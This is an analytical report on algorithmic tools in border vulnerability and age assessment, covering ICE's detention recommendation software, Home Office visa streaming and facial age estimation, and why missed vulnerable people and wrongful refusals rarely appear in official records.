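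After the program lost one of its possible recommendations, releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Losing that option should have made little difference if officers had been judging each case for themselves. The program now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, yet officers overrode that advice only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release, which undid some of the officers' departures from the program's advice.

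Automation bias alone cannot explain what Hausman found. Before the change, officers had rejected the advice to release someone well over half the time, so they were able to disagree with a computer. But they almost never rejected the advice to detain, even though ICE required them to review the advice in every case.

Judges seem to behave differently from ICE officers. In one study of criminal bail that Hausman cites, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release people and more than half of recommendations to detain them. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may follow recommendations to detain so closely because they answer to supervisors and lack a judge's independence. This matters for vulnerability assessment at borders because the reviewer there also usually works for the authority that chose the tool.

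Hausman could not isolate the effect of removing the release recommendation, because ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time and sent two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors. He also had no demographic data, so he could not compare groups. His study is strong evidence that the software changed officers' decisions, but it does not establish how many of the lost releases would have been correct.

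### Why an override rate proves nothing by itself

Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and officials override 76 of the 1,000. Whether their review helps depends on how many of those 76 were wrong.

| Overrides that are right | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 76 | 76 | 0 | 24 |
| Half | 38 | 38 | 100 |
| One in ten, as if chosen at random | 7.6 | 68.4 | About 161 |
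| None | 0 | 76 | 176 |

If officials choose well which recommendations to override, they remove most of the errors. If they choose at random, about one override in ten corrects a wrong recommendation, because one recommendation in ten is wrong. The other overrides turn good recommendations into bad decisions, leaving the authority with more errors than it would have without any review. The published override rate is 7.6% in every row.

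If a share p of the overrides is right, the number of errors left is 100 − 76p + 76(1 − p), or 176 − 152p. This is below 100 only if p is more than one half. Review therefore reduces errors only if officials are right in more than half of their overrides, however many they make.

That calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are in vulnerability assessment. Suppose an authority considers a missed case five times as harmful as a false flag. Adding flags then does more good than harm on average if more than one in six of the added flags is right, while removing flags does so only if more than five in six of the removals are right. If an authority published figures for added and removed flags separately, outsiders could at least see which kind of mistake its officials were risking. In the ICE program, researchers learned much more from the direction of the overrides than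 from their total number.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the tool is accurate, that officials aren't paying attention, or that the authority has rewritten the tool to agree with them. At ICE, the third explanation was at least partly correct.

### Two British tools and the effort of disagreeing

From 2015 until 2020, the British Home Office used a streaming tool that sorted visa applications into green, amber and red. The tool assessed the risk an applicant posed, not the applicant's vulnerability, and nationality was one of its inputs. Officials still decided every application, but they scrutinized red ones more and were more likely to refuse them. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British charity, challenged the tool in court, and the Home Office withdrew it in August 2020, before a judge had ruled.

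The charity argued that the tool created a feedback loop in which refusals helped determine which nationalities counted as risky, and applicants of those nationalities then faced more suspicion and more refusals. This resembles what happened at ICE, where reviewers' decisions also became evidence for the tool's next recommendations. Even if officials were right to refuse many red applications, they could have missed similar problems in green ones.

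A later Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends which cases immigration enforcement staff should act on. Its inputs include health information, but it is not mainly a vulnerability tool. The Home Office has described it as rules-based and said that officials review every recommendation. In 2024 Privacy International reported, based on documents released under freedom of information law, that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but did not have to give a reason for accepting one.

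Requiring officials to give a written reason when they reject a recommendation discourages them from departing from the rules on a whim and gives managers something to check. But it also means that agreeing is always quicker. When an official has a long queue, even two minutes of typing may be enough to make them accept the recommendation in a doubtful case. The authority could remove the imbalance by asking for a short reason either way, or for a random sample of accepted recommendations.

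The RCA also required officers to give reasons only when they disagreed with it, yet they rejected most of its recommendations to release people. The extra effort evidently did not stop officers who wanted to detain someone, so redesigning the form would probably have done little for the people they detained. A redesign might help more where officials have no strong preference and are short of time.

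### What controlled experiments add

Records from real cases rarely show which decisions were right. In an experiment, researchers can choose the advice people receive and see how they respond, but the setting lacks much of the pressure of the real job.

In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published as *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), about 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated by gender, and others from one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions were less biased when the advice was fair, although participants' own prejudices still affected the decisions.

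The experiment did not involve border work, but discrimination is just as hard to see in a single border file. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests first and wanted guidance on when to override the system. Border officials may well put their ministry's interests first and want the same guidance.

Other experiments are less discouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people in the Netherlands followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert, even when other information gave reason to doubt it. They ran the test on 605 people, then another 904, then 1,345 civil servants. They did not find that people deferred more to the algorithm in any of the three groups.

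The researchers found a different problem in the second group. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from a person or a computer, but the civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the civil servants were more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. If that explanation is correct, officials can learn to be careful, but in this case they learned only after families had been harmed, and the effect may not last.

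Neither study recreates the pressures of an asylum screening. The Dutch result gives good reason to doubt that officials always defer to computers, but the Joint Research Centre's result suggests they can't be relied on to notice when a computer's advice is biased. Both fit the evidence from ICE, where officers were quite willing to reject advice but did not do so in a way that protected the people it harmed.

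### Reviewers who did help

The clearest example of useful review comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls to report possible abuse or neglect, a program scores the likelihood that the child will later be taken from home, and a call worker decides whether the agency should investigate. This is closer to vulnerability assessment than the ICE program is, because a high score can lead to protection for the child, although it can also lead to an unwelcome investigation of the family.

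For a time, a technical fault made the program display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared those scores with the ones the program should have shown. It found that call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, which a count of how often they disagreed with the program would not have shown.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) examined four years of decisions in the same setting. The gap between the shares of Black and white children the agency investigated was 9 percentage points, but would have been 20 if the agency had followed the program alone. A smaller gap does not prove that the individual decisions were more accurate, but in interviews the workers described looking at the whole situation and allowing for factors the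 program did not use.

One of those things was the caller's allegation, which the worker had heard but the score did not include. The officials who checked airline passenger matches also had information that the program lacked and could use it to check the result.

A private conversation or a nurse's note could give border reviewers the same advantage. But ICE's supervisors often knew about a vulnerability because an officer had marked it on the form, and they still detained most of the vulnerable people they were free to release.

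## Why missed and wrongly rejected people do not appear in the records

Koulish and Evans could not say how many vulnerable people ICE's officers had failed to mark, and more data of the same kind would not have helped, because an assessment record contains only what the officer and the program concluded. A person both missed looks the same in the records as a person with no special needs. Many people whom an authority wrongly refuses are just as hard to find afterwards, for somewhat different reasons.

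### Answers only for the people somebody examined

Researchers call the main difficulty the selective-labels problem. A label is the correct answer for a past case, which can be used to check a prediction. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant will miss the next hearing only if the judge releases him. Because the judge's decisions determine which cases have labels, those cases are not a random sample, and a program that does well on them may do worse on everyone else.

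In vulnerability assessment, the label is usually a specialist's finding. Under one-sided review, only people the tool flags see a specialist. Suppose 10,000 people arrive in a year and the tool flags 2,200 of them. Specialists examine all 2,200, make no mistakes, and confirm that 1,400 are vulnerable. The table shows two possibilities for the people they did not examine.

| | If 2,000 arrivals are vulnerable | If 3,400 arrivals are vulnerable |
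|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Confirmed by specialists | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| False flags | 800 | 800 |
| Not flagged, never examined | 7,800 | 7,800 |
| Missed cases | 600 | 2,000 |
| Share of vulnerable people found | 70% | 41% |

The authority's records contain the first four rows, which are identical. If m is the number of missed cases, the tool finds 1,400 / (1,400 + m) of the vulnerable people. The records show only that m is at most 7,800, so from the records alone, the tool could be finding anywhere from about 15% to all of them.

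An authority can easily hide this gap without meaning to. If its database marks everyone as "not vulnerable" until a specialist confirms otherwise, an analyst will calculate that the tool was right about 9,200 of 10,000 people, or 92%. The true figure is 86% in the first case and 72% in the second. Some medical datasets have the same defect because they record untested patients as healthy. If developers retrain the tool on the authority's records, it learns to classify people like those it missed as not vulnerable. Forti warns of such feedback loops in border systems.

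Visible errors also attract more effort than invisible ones. A manager who wants fewer false flags can raise the tool's threshold. If the next 10,000 arrivals are similar, the tool might flag 1,300 people, of whom specialists confirm 1,050. The share of correct flags would rise from 64% to 81%, and the manager could present this as progress in the annual report. The tool would also miss 350 more vulnerable people, but those misses would not appear in the new records.

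In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes a similar problem from his work with a lender as a graduate student. The company wanted to know whether software could improve on its loan officers' decisions. He could check whether borrowers repaid loans that the officers had approved and the software would have refused, but he had no repayment records for loans that only the software would have approved, because those loans were never made. The observable mistakes mainly cost the lender money, while the unobservable ones mainly hurt applicants. One-sided review of vulnerability divides errors in much the same way.

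### Why statistics cannot simply fill the gap

Analysts can try to estimate the missing labels from similar people who were examined, but the estimate depends on strong assumptions. One is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those whom specialists examined are as likely to be vulnerable as those they did not examine. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that under this assumption, if every kind of person also has some chance of being examined, an analyst can work out how accurate and how fair an algorithm could be. The case of the nineteen-year-old woman shows why the assumption is doubtful at a border. Her record is identical to that of a woman who truthfully said that she was not pregnant and that nobody had threatened her, because it lacks the facts that distinguish them.

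The condition that everyone has some chance of being examined is also hard to meet. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this assumption as rarely reasonable, because people whom decision-makers easily screen out never enter the labelled data. If officers never refer healthy-looking young men for examination, the authority has no cases from which to estimate how many of them are torture survivors.

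Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution for bail decisions that uses the differences between judges, since a lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would have kept in jail. A fixed score offers less of this variation, because officers who follow the same threshold all leave the same people unexamined.

Researchers can measure how much missing outcomes reduce accuracy in a simulation, where they know every outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) did this for child-maltreatment hotlines, where the agency learns the outcome of a call only if a worker decides that the agency should investigate. When the simulation withheld the outcomes of calls that were not investigated, every method that learned from outcomes became less accurate. A border authority cannot run this check on its own records because it does not know the missing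 outcomes.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Liu and colleagues warn that figures computed only from observed outcomes may misstate a system's performance, and that the documents the Act requires may leave out the cases that matter most. An authority could complete all these documents correctly without knowing whether its tool finds 70% or 41% of vulnerable people.

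### No agreed right answer

Examining all 10,000 arrivals would not show how many errors a tool made unless the examiners agreed on who is vulnerable. *Towards Vulnerability Assessments that Support the Customized Implementation of Asylum Law* (Leboeuf, Brun and colleagues, 2022) reports on a study of seven countries, including Belgium, Germany, Italy, Norway and Canada, that included 216 interviews with social workers, aid workers, asylum officials and judges. The study found a great deal of uncertainty about how to assess vulnerability and which needs to address. Belgium used a standard questionnaire and Norway a set of routine questions, but in all the countries much depended on the discretion of individual officials. Two competent specialists could therefore disagree about the same person, and a tool that matched one specialist's judgment would be wrong by the other's standard.

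Some of the answers are facts that a test can establish, such as whether a woman is pregnant. Others are judgements that no test can settle, such as whether her debt to a threatening man makes her a trafficking victim, or whether she needs to leave the border procedure. *Judging facts, judging norms* notes that developers often assume a system that predicts the facts is suitable for helping people make judgements. A tool could get every fact in a file right and still reach a different conclusion from the specialists. Before publishing an accuracy figure, the authority would have to choose whether it was measuring facts or judgements.

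Authorities record an asylum decision for nearly everyone who stays in the procedure, but these decisions do not reliably show who was vulnerable, since a seriously ill person may have no claim to asylum. Decisions also change with events and policy. According to EIN's *Asylum claims decline by 21% in year ending June 2026* (2026), the share of Syrians to whom Britain granted asylum fell from 98% to 10%. The Assad government had fallen in December 2024, so the drop does not mean that the earlier decisions were wrong. But a developer who used them as the correct answers would train the tool on a standard that officials no longer applied.

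Another problem is that people often disclose the most serious matters late. A Norwegian social worker told Leboeuf and colleagues that staff notice things like deafness and disability at the start, but people need to settle down before they can talk about what happened at home or on the journey. Victims of sexual violence may be unwilling to mention it in a short first meeting with an official. A tool's results might therefore match specialists' findings from the seventh day very well but their findings from six months later poorly.

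The later finding is not necessarily the better standard, because the asylum procedure can itself make people vulnerable, as Leboeuf and colleagues point out. If a man is severely depressed after waiting half a year, the screening may have missed his illness, or he may have been well when he was screened. A Belgian judge described a related difficulty to them, in which an apparently strong young man breaks down at his hearing from an undiagnosed trauma that his file would not have mentioned.

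Even when someone discovers a vulnerability, the information may not reach the people who need it. In the European countries studied, asylum officials and judges often did not consider what social workers in the reception centres had found. The researchers suggest adding a separate vulnerability section to each asylum file, where everyone involved would record their observations. This would help the applicant and also let an auditor compare the first assessment with later ones.

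### People whom the authority loses sight of

To make that kind of comparison, the authority has to follow people through the whole system. This is not yet possible in Britain, according to *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog. The Home Office, the courts and local councils have no shared identifier for tracking a person or a case. The watchdog also found duplicate data entry and spreadsheets that staff keep to work around the main systems.

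The auditors tried to find out what had happened to 5,000 people who claimed asylum in January 2023. By September 2025, 2,812 (56%) had no final outcome. Bancroft reported in the Independent that this group included 1,369 people whose claims were withdrawn, disqualified or suspended. The auditors counted these claims as unresolved because the Home Office did not know what had happened to the claimants. EIN describes 41% of the same sample as "in limbo", evidently using a narrower definition.

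Authorities usually learn nothing more about a person after removing them. The National Audit Office's analysis follows people only until they leave the asylum system, either with protection or by removal. New evidence may emerge about someone wrongly granted asylum, because they remain in the country. But if an official wrongly refuses a trafficking victim and the state deports her, the proof of the mistake may be that her traffickers find her again, in a country where the official has no reason to look. The most serious wrongful rejections are therefore probably among the least likely to appear in statistics.

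### Two tests of discrimination

The simplest way for an authority to test whether its tool treats two groups of arrivals equally is to check for equal flag rates, meaning that the tool flags the same proportion of each group. Researchers call this statistical parity. The authority can also check for equal missed-case rates, meaning that the tool overlooks the same proportion of the vulnerable people in each group.

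A tool can pass either test and fail the other. In this example, each group has 1,000 members, but one contains twice as many vulnerable people, perhaps because its members took a more dangerous route.

| | Tool X, group A | Tool X, group B | Tool Y, group A | Tool Y, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people | 200 | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| People flagged | 200 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Vulnerable people flagged | 150 | 180 | 150 | 300 |
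| Flag rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Missed-case rate | 25% | 55% | 25% | 25% |

Tool X flags both groups at the same rate but misses more than half of the vulnerable people in group B. Tool Y flags group B twice as often, which might look like bias, but vulnerable people in both groups have the same chance of being helped. Since the main harm comes from being missed, equal missed-case rates are generally the better test. However, they are harder to check. The authority can calculate flag rates without knowing who is vulnerable, but to calculate a missed-case rate it needs to know how many vulnerable people the tool missed, which one-sided review does not reveal.

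The confirmed cases can also mislead. Tool X fails group B, yet specialists would confirm 90% of its flags in that group, compared with 75% in group A. A casual reader would conclude that the tool works better for group B. A careful analyst might suspect from the higher rate that members of group B have to show much stronger signs before the tool flags them, but the rate alone would not establish that.

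Liu and colleagues show that an auditor can sometimes prove that a different algorithm would be more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes turn out to be. The result holds for one common measure of accuracy, with fairness defined as equal flag rates. Such a proof could be enough to reject a bad tool, but the authority would still not know how many vulnerable people either algorithm misses. The paper is a preliminary draft and does not yet apply the method to real cases.

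All these calculations assume that the authority knows which group each person belongs to. Border officials normally record nationality, age and sex, but not necessarily ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Tomasev, Leader Maynard and Gabriel (2022), in *Manifestations of Xenophobia in AI Systems*, observe that the usual fairness methods concentrate on race and gender and work much less well for characteristics that organisations seldom record. Their main concern was hostility to foreigners, and they found very little testing of AI for it.

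Nationality is a poor substitute for ethnicity. Suppose arrivals from one country include 100 vulnerable people from the majority and 100 from a persecuted minority, and the tool misses 20 of the majority and 60 of the minority. Its missed-case rate for that nationality is 40%. If the rate for every other nationality is also 40%, a comparison by nationality will not show the difference between the two groups.

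An authority could start recording ethnicity, but it would have to ask people who may have fled because a government kept lists of people's ethnicity. Some would refuse to answer or lie. Tomasev and colleagues note that immigrants sometimes conceal their identity to avoid hostility, so a gay man might not disclose his sexuality even if the form asked about it. Protecting people's privacy therefore conflicts with finding out whether the state discriminates against them. The authority also benefits from leaving this conflict unresolved, because nobody can calculate disparities between groups without the data.

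### A tool changes the officers too

Ministries usually want to know whether officers do better with the tool than without it. D'Amour points out that analysts can run software on old cases, but cannot see how an officer who had its advice would have decided the same case without it. They could compare those decisions with officers' earlier ones, but that works only if somebody measured officers' missed cases before they had the tool. The people arriving must also be similar in both periods, and a new war or smuggling route can change that within months.

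After a few years, the authority may have no officers left who work as they did before the score was introduced. Experienced officers may ask only the questions that count towards the score, and stop writing down odd remarks or trembling hands because the form has no place for them. New recruits will never have done the job without a score. Hausman found at ICE that software can change officers' decisions a great deal.

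The tool may also influence the specialists who confirm its flags. The method that D'Amour discusses assumes that the outcome of a decision does not depend on whether a person or a machine made it. That is reasonable for a loan, because whether a borrower repays does not depend on who approved the application. But a specialist who sees a high vulnerability score may ask more questions and be more inclined to find a problem. Some of the 1,400 confirmations in the example might then reflect the specialists' trust in the tool, and the authority would be wrong to count those as evidence that the tool is accurate.

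### What appeals reveal

Successful appeals provide the most evidence of wrongful rejection. These appeals concern asylum claims, not vulnerability assessments, and failing to flag someone as vulnerable normally produces no formal decision to appeal. But asylum appeals show how difficult it is to estimate an error rate from corrected decisions.

According to the *AIDA Country Report on the United Kingdom* by ECRE, a European alliance of refugee organisations, the British appeals system closed 26,067 asylum cases in 2025. Judges decided 14,117 of them and found for the applicant in 39.5%, or about 5,600. About 8,100 cases, 31% of all those closed, were withdrawn, the vast majority because the Home Office withdrew its own refusal so that it could grant permission to stay or reconsider the case.

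These figures give different failure rates depending on what is counted. Judges overturned 39.5% of the refusals they ruled on, but those overturned refusals made up only 21% of all closed cases. If every withdrawal is also counted as a failed refusal, that share rises to about 52%, which is somewhat too high because the Home Office may have refused some of those people again.

The appeal success rate also changes for reasons that may have little to do with the quality of the original decisions. *Britain's asylum appeals backlog doubles in a year under Labour* (Quinn, 2026) reports that 36% of appeals succeeded in the last quarter of 2025, down from 46% a year earlier. This fall could reflect withdrawals rather than better decisions. Over the course of 2025, the share of closed cases that ended in withdrawal rose from 17% to 42%. If the Home Office was abandoning its weakest refusals before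 they reached a judge, the success rate would have fallen even if officials were making as many mistakes as before. *UK asylum appeals backlog hits new record high* (LBC, 2026) reports a rate of 40% in the first quarter of 2026.

Appeal success rates can overstate the number of wrong refusals. People with weak cases may not appeal, so the success rate could be higher than it would be if everyone refused had appealed. Appeals also took 67 weeks on average in early 2026, and the National Audit Office notes that time spent waiting can itself make success more likely. A judge may allow an appeal because conditions in the home country have worsened, even though the refusal was correct when the official made it.

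Other influences work in the opposite direction. ECRE reports that most appellants in 2025 could not find a legal aid lawyer, so some of them probably lost good cases. Refused applicants who are traumatised, illiterate or in detention may never appeal, and these are the people a vulnerability assessment ought to find. It is hard to tell which effect is largest, so the appeal rate is not even a reliable upper or lower limit on the share of refusals that were wrong.

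Checks on a sample of decisions avoid some of this bias because they do not depend on who appeals. The National Audit Office noted that 42% of sampled asylum decisions in the year to May 2025 had serious errors. Such a check may overstate wrongful rejection, since a badly reasoned decision can still reach the right result. It can also miss wrongful rejections, because a checker who reads a tidy file will not discover a rape that the interviewer never asked about. This second problem is realistic, since a study by the UN refugee agency, cited by ECRE, traced many faulty decisions to the interview, where officials had failed to establish key facts or clear up inconsistencies.

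### Later findings and inspections of detention

Findings by doctors and anti-trafficking organisations relate more closely to vulnerability. In Italy, the local commissions that decide asylum claims can refer applicants to specialist anti-trafficking groups. Leboeuf and colleagues report that these referrals identified more people at risk of exploitation, whose situation had often stayed hidden in the asylum interview. This is good evidence that ordinary interviews miss such people, but the number identified understates how many are missed because it includes only those whom somebody thought to refer.

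Such counts can also mislead over time. When an authority improves its referrals, its recorded error rate rises because it discovers more of its earlier mistakes. A neighbouring country that refers nobody will report no missed cases. A late medical finding may also overstate the failures of the first assessment if the illness began afterwards, particularly for someone who has spent months in detention.

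Inspections of detention centres have similar limits. Britain detained 22,996 people under immigration powers in 2025, of whom 13,418 had claimed asylum at some point. A doctor who examines some of the detainees at a centre may find torture survivors whom the authority never identified. These missed survivors would probably make up a larger share of detainees than of all arrivals if the authority releases at least some of the people it flags. The doctor's count would still be too low as a national total, because it leaves out missed survivors whom the authority removed before the visit and those who went without support in an ordinary reception centre.

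An inspector who finds a vulnerable person in a cell also has to determine whether officials missed the vulnerability or, as at ICE, marked the person as vulnerable and detained them anyway.

### Are appeals and complaints enough?

Border authorities could reply that this is too much to ask. No public service knows all its mistakes, and asylum authorities already receive more correction than most. Independent judges hear evidence, allow thousands of appeals a year and give reasons that officials can learn from. Complaints expose faults quickly, as they did with CBP One, and lawsuits led the Home Office to withdraw its visa-sorting tool. An authority might reasonably prefer this evidence from real disputes to a statistician's estimate of how many people it has overlooked.

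The reply is fairly convincing for errors that people can see. A refused applicant receives a letter, and someone whose phone rejects her photograph knows the app has failed. Judges can also hear new evidence, so a successful appeal is more informative than a second official's reading of the same file. An authority that studied its lost appeals carefully would probably find faults in its interviews and tools.

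It is much less convincing for missed cases. The nineteen-year-old woman does not know that a program scored her, and to complain she would have to tell an official what she had been afraid to say in the hall. Forti argues that people harmed by errors in EU border systems have inadequate remedies, partly because it is unclear who is responsible for the errors. The EU has since adopted the AI Act, which includes a right to an explanation, but that right may not cover many vulnerability tools.

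Even a working complaints system would not show how many people a tool misses. Suppose the authority with 10,000 arrivals receives 20 justified complaints from people its tool missed. Those 20 could be one in 30 of 600 missed people, or one in 100 of 2,000. The authority can correct those cases and perhaps the questions that caused them, but to find out how many others were missed, someone would have to examine people who were not flagged and did not complain.

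## Facial age estimation for asylum seekers in the United Kingdom

Being a child is one kind of vulnerability that British border officers assess. They judge the age of several thousand asylum seekers a year, and social workers later reassess some of those the officers decided were adults. The Home Office wants officers to start consulting software in 2027 that estimates age from a photograph. This is the best-documented current plan to use software in a vulnerability assessment, with official statistics on the officers' decisions, a leaked government test of the software, and public American test results for the chosen supplier.

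### How officers decide age now

Some asylum seekers who look older say they are under 18 but have no reliable documents. Immigration officers make an initial decision about their age from their appearance and demeanour, often soon after they arrive by small boat. According to the Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide to its plans, the department treats a person as an adult without further inquiry only if two officers independently find that appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" someone "significantly over 18". If the officers doubt the person's claim but do not reach this threshold, the person goes to a local council as a child, and social workers usually investigate their age thoroughly, which can take from a few hours to eight weeks.

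An asylum seeker whom officers class as an adult goes into adult accommodation, may face detention, and loses the right to have a responsible adult at the asylum interview. Jha (2026), in *Classified Before Heard*, points out that officers can make this decision without a social worker and that the person cannot appeal, only ask a court for judicial review. In 2021 the Supreme Court upheld the policy, reasoning that people should challenge wrong decisions in individual cases.

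If officers are unsure of a person's age and treat them as a child, the case routinely goes to social workers. But a child whom officers class as an adult gets a second assessment only if they approach a council or if a lawyer, charity or accommodation provider refers them.

### How often they are wrong

In the year to March 2026, 6,420 asylum seekers had their age assessed for the first time, about 7% of everyone who claimed asylum. The Home Office's *How many people have their age assessed?* (2026) reports that 43% were found to be adults. It also reports the status, by April 2026, of the cases of 1,885 people whose first assessment, between July and December 2025, put them at 18 or over.

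| Position in April 2026 | People |
|---|---|
| Later found to be a child | 326 |
| Assessed again and apparently confirmed as an adult | 246 |
| Awaiting the result of a further assessment | 377 |
| No further assessment | 936 |
| Total | 1,885 |

The department's headline figure is 17%, or 326 of 1,885 people, but the same 326 are 57% of the 572 who had received a second decision. The officers' error rate is probably lower than 57%, because people who ask for another assessment are more likely to be children than people who don't. It is probably higher than 17%, because that figure counts as adults everyone still waiting and every child who never found a council to ask. The 1,885 also include people who admitted being over 18. The 326 are children according to the best available judgement, but social workers can be wrong too, and the Home Office acknowledges that no method determines age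 precisely.

Officers also mistake adults for children. Between July 2025 and March 2026, councils found that 28% of the people whose ages they assessed were adults, and officers had presumably sent some of those adults to them as children.

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration reported on the system in July 2025. Inspectors sampled 100 initial age decisions from 2023–24. According to Jha, councils later decided the ages of 29 people in the sample whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 of them (76%) were children. This group is very small and has the same bias towards people who had reason to ask again. Parliament's research office, POST, notes that the inspectors also found officers' decisions inconsistent. LBC's *AI face-scanning tool to check age of asylum seekers* lists inadequate training for some staff at the Dover reception centre among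 the inspectorate's criticisms. The inspectors thought some wrong decisions were "inevitable" without a foolproof test of age.

The Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity for survivors of torture and trafficking, counted 755 children whom officers had wrongly identified as adults in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*. Some such children are detained, and Human Trafficking Search's *94 children mistakenly sent to detention under UK-France migration scheme* describes how this happened under one returns agreement. Policy limits the detention of unaccompanied children to 24 hours, but in two cases officials took at least 40 days to settle the person's age.

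### From a photograph to an age

Unlike facial recognition, facial age estimation does not search a database or identify anyone. POST divides the process into capturing an image, converting the face into a set of numbers, and passing those numbers to a model trained on photographs of people of known age. The Week's *The UK's AI experiment on children seeking asylum*, drawing on the computer scientist Oli Buckley, lists some of the features the model uses, such as wrinkles near the eyes, the surface of the skin, and the shape of the bones and flesh beneath it. The output is closer to a range, such as "most likely between 17 and 21", than to a single age, such as "18".

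Testers usually report the mean absolute error, which is the average number of years by which estimates miss the true age. If the software estimates that one 17-year-old is 15 and another is 20, the errors are two and three years, and the mean is two and a half. This measure doesn't show whether estimates are too high or too low, which is what matters most in an asylum case. The estimate of 15 does the first child no harm, but the estimate of 20 may leave the second without a guardian.

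According to the Home Office, even the top systems have an error of around 2.5 years between the ages of 16 and 18. Newer systems may do better. Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* reports that the best algorithm for 13- to 17-year-olds had a mean error of 1.45 years in results that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated in November 2026. That test used Mexican visa photographs, and the company that made the algorithm is not the Home Office's supplier. An error of 1.45 years would still matter in Britain, because 83% of the 4,275 unaccompanied children who claimed asylum in the year to June 2026 were 16 or 17, according to the Home Office's *How many people claim asylum in the UK?* (2026).

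### A plan with the main choices still open

Ministers announced in July 2025 that they had chosen facial age estimation over X-rays and MRI scans. Their statement, published by UK Parliament, argued that it could produce results much faster, at a fraction of the cost, and without a medical procedure. These are real advantages over scanning a teenager's bones, but they are less useful for comparing the software with a better interview. EIN recorded at the time that the original aim was to integrate the technology fully during 2026, subject to testing.

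In May 2026 the Home Office gave a £322,000 contract to the British company Akhter Computers, with the German firm Cognitec supplying the algorithm. The Home Office now plans to test the software throughout 2026 and start using it at the border in 2027. In a written answer that July, the Home Office (2026) told Parliament that it had made no final decisions on how the system would work, including "how results will be displayed and weighted", but promised to publish guidance. By December 2026 it did not appear to have published any trial results.

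Officially, deployment depends on the trials, but the border security minister, Alex Norris, sounded more certain when the department awarded the contract. He said the government was "rolling out AI technology to put a stop to" false claims by adults, so that it could detain and remove those responsible.

### The leaked evaluation

The department had already tested seven companies' algorithms on 2.5 million images. It refused a freedom of information request for the results, arguing that officials needed a "safe space" for debate, but the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained a leaked copy dated April 2025. Most of the images were photographs for visas and residence permits, and a smaller share showed asylum seekers. Only about 500 people had photographs from their first encounter with officials, when disputes about age usually arise.

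The report mainly discusses the best-performing supplier, and it is unclear whether that was Cognitec. This supplier's software tended to overestimate the age of minors, and on average it estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. It performed worse for females. The average error for Sub-Saharan African males was double that of other groups, and for Sub-Saharan African girls under 18 it was 4.6 years, large enough for an overestimate to classify a 14-year-old as an adult.

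Officers would also use the software most often on these people. Sub-Saharan Africans were the largest group in age disputes in 2025. Eritreans, Sudanese and Somalis were among the five nationalities that made up two-thirds of small-boat arrivals in the year to June 2026, according to the Home Office's *Summary of latest statistics* (2026).

A test on visa photographs measures how well an algorithm estimates age from a clear picture of a documented person. A person arriving at Dover has no documents and may not have slept. The leaked report describes the first-encounter photographs as "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people. Officials could not tell whether the software did badly on them because of the poor images or because of the people's physical condition, and they suspected that stress and hard travel had made some people look older. If the age on file for a person without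 papers came from an earlier assessment, the test shows only whether the software's estimate matches the assessors' estimate.

In July 2026 the minister told Parliament that a test on about 2.5 million images, almost certainly the same exercise, had shown "promising performance and accuracy". That may be a fair description of the overall result, but an average over millions of visa photographs can look good even if the results are poor for 500 people who have just arrived by boat. The minister had been asked about bias and differing error rates, but gave no error rate for any group.

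### Cognitec's results in American tests

Lighthouse Reports separately analysed NIST's public results for the algorithm that Cognitec submitted in April 2026. Press coverage sometimes treats these results and the leaked evaluation as one source, and Jha attributes a NIST figure to the leaked evaluation. The distinction matters because the leaked evaluation may concern another company. The NIST figures are for Cognitec, the Home Office's supplier, though not necessarily for the version the Home Office has bought.

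NIST used several sets of photographs. In one, immigration staff took the pictures during interviews, with proper lighting and a plain background. In another, border officers used a webcam under time pressure, so some faces are off-angle or too dark. Cognitec's algorithm classed more than a third of 16-year-olds in the interview photographs as 18 or over, and more than two-thirds in the border photographs. Across all the datasets, it classed more than half of 16-year-old West Africans as adults but fewer than a quarter of 16-year-old Eastern Europeans. Boys were misclassified more often than girls in the border photographs, but less often in the interview photographs.

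The misclassification rates that Lighthouse Reports analysed cover only people aged 16 and 25, so they do not measure how well the algorithm classifies a 19-year-old who claims to be 17, the case that worries ministers most. The rates also come from American photographs, and a British officer with a good camera might take better pictures than a webcam in a booth. Lighthouse Reports thinks conditions in Britain could equally be worse, because NIST's tests are fairly controlled.

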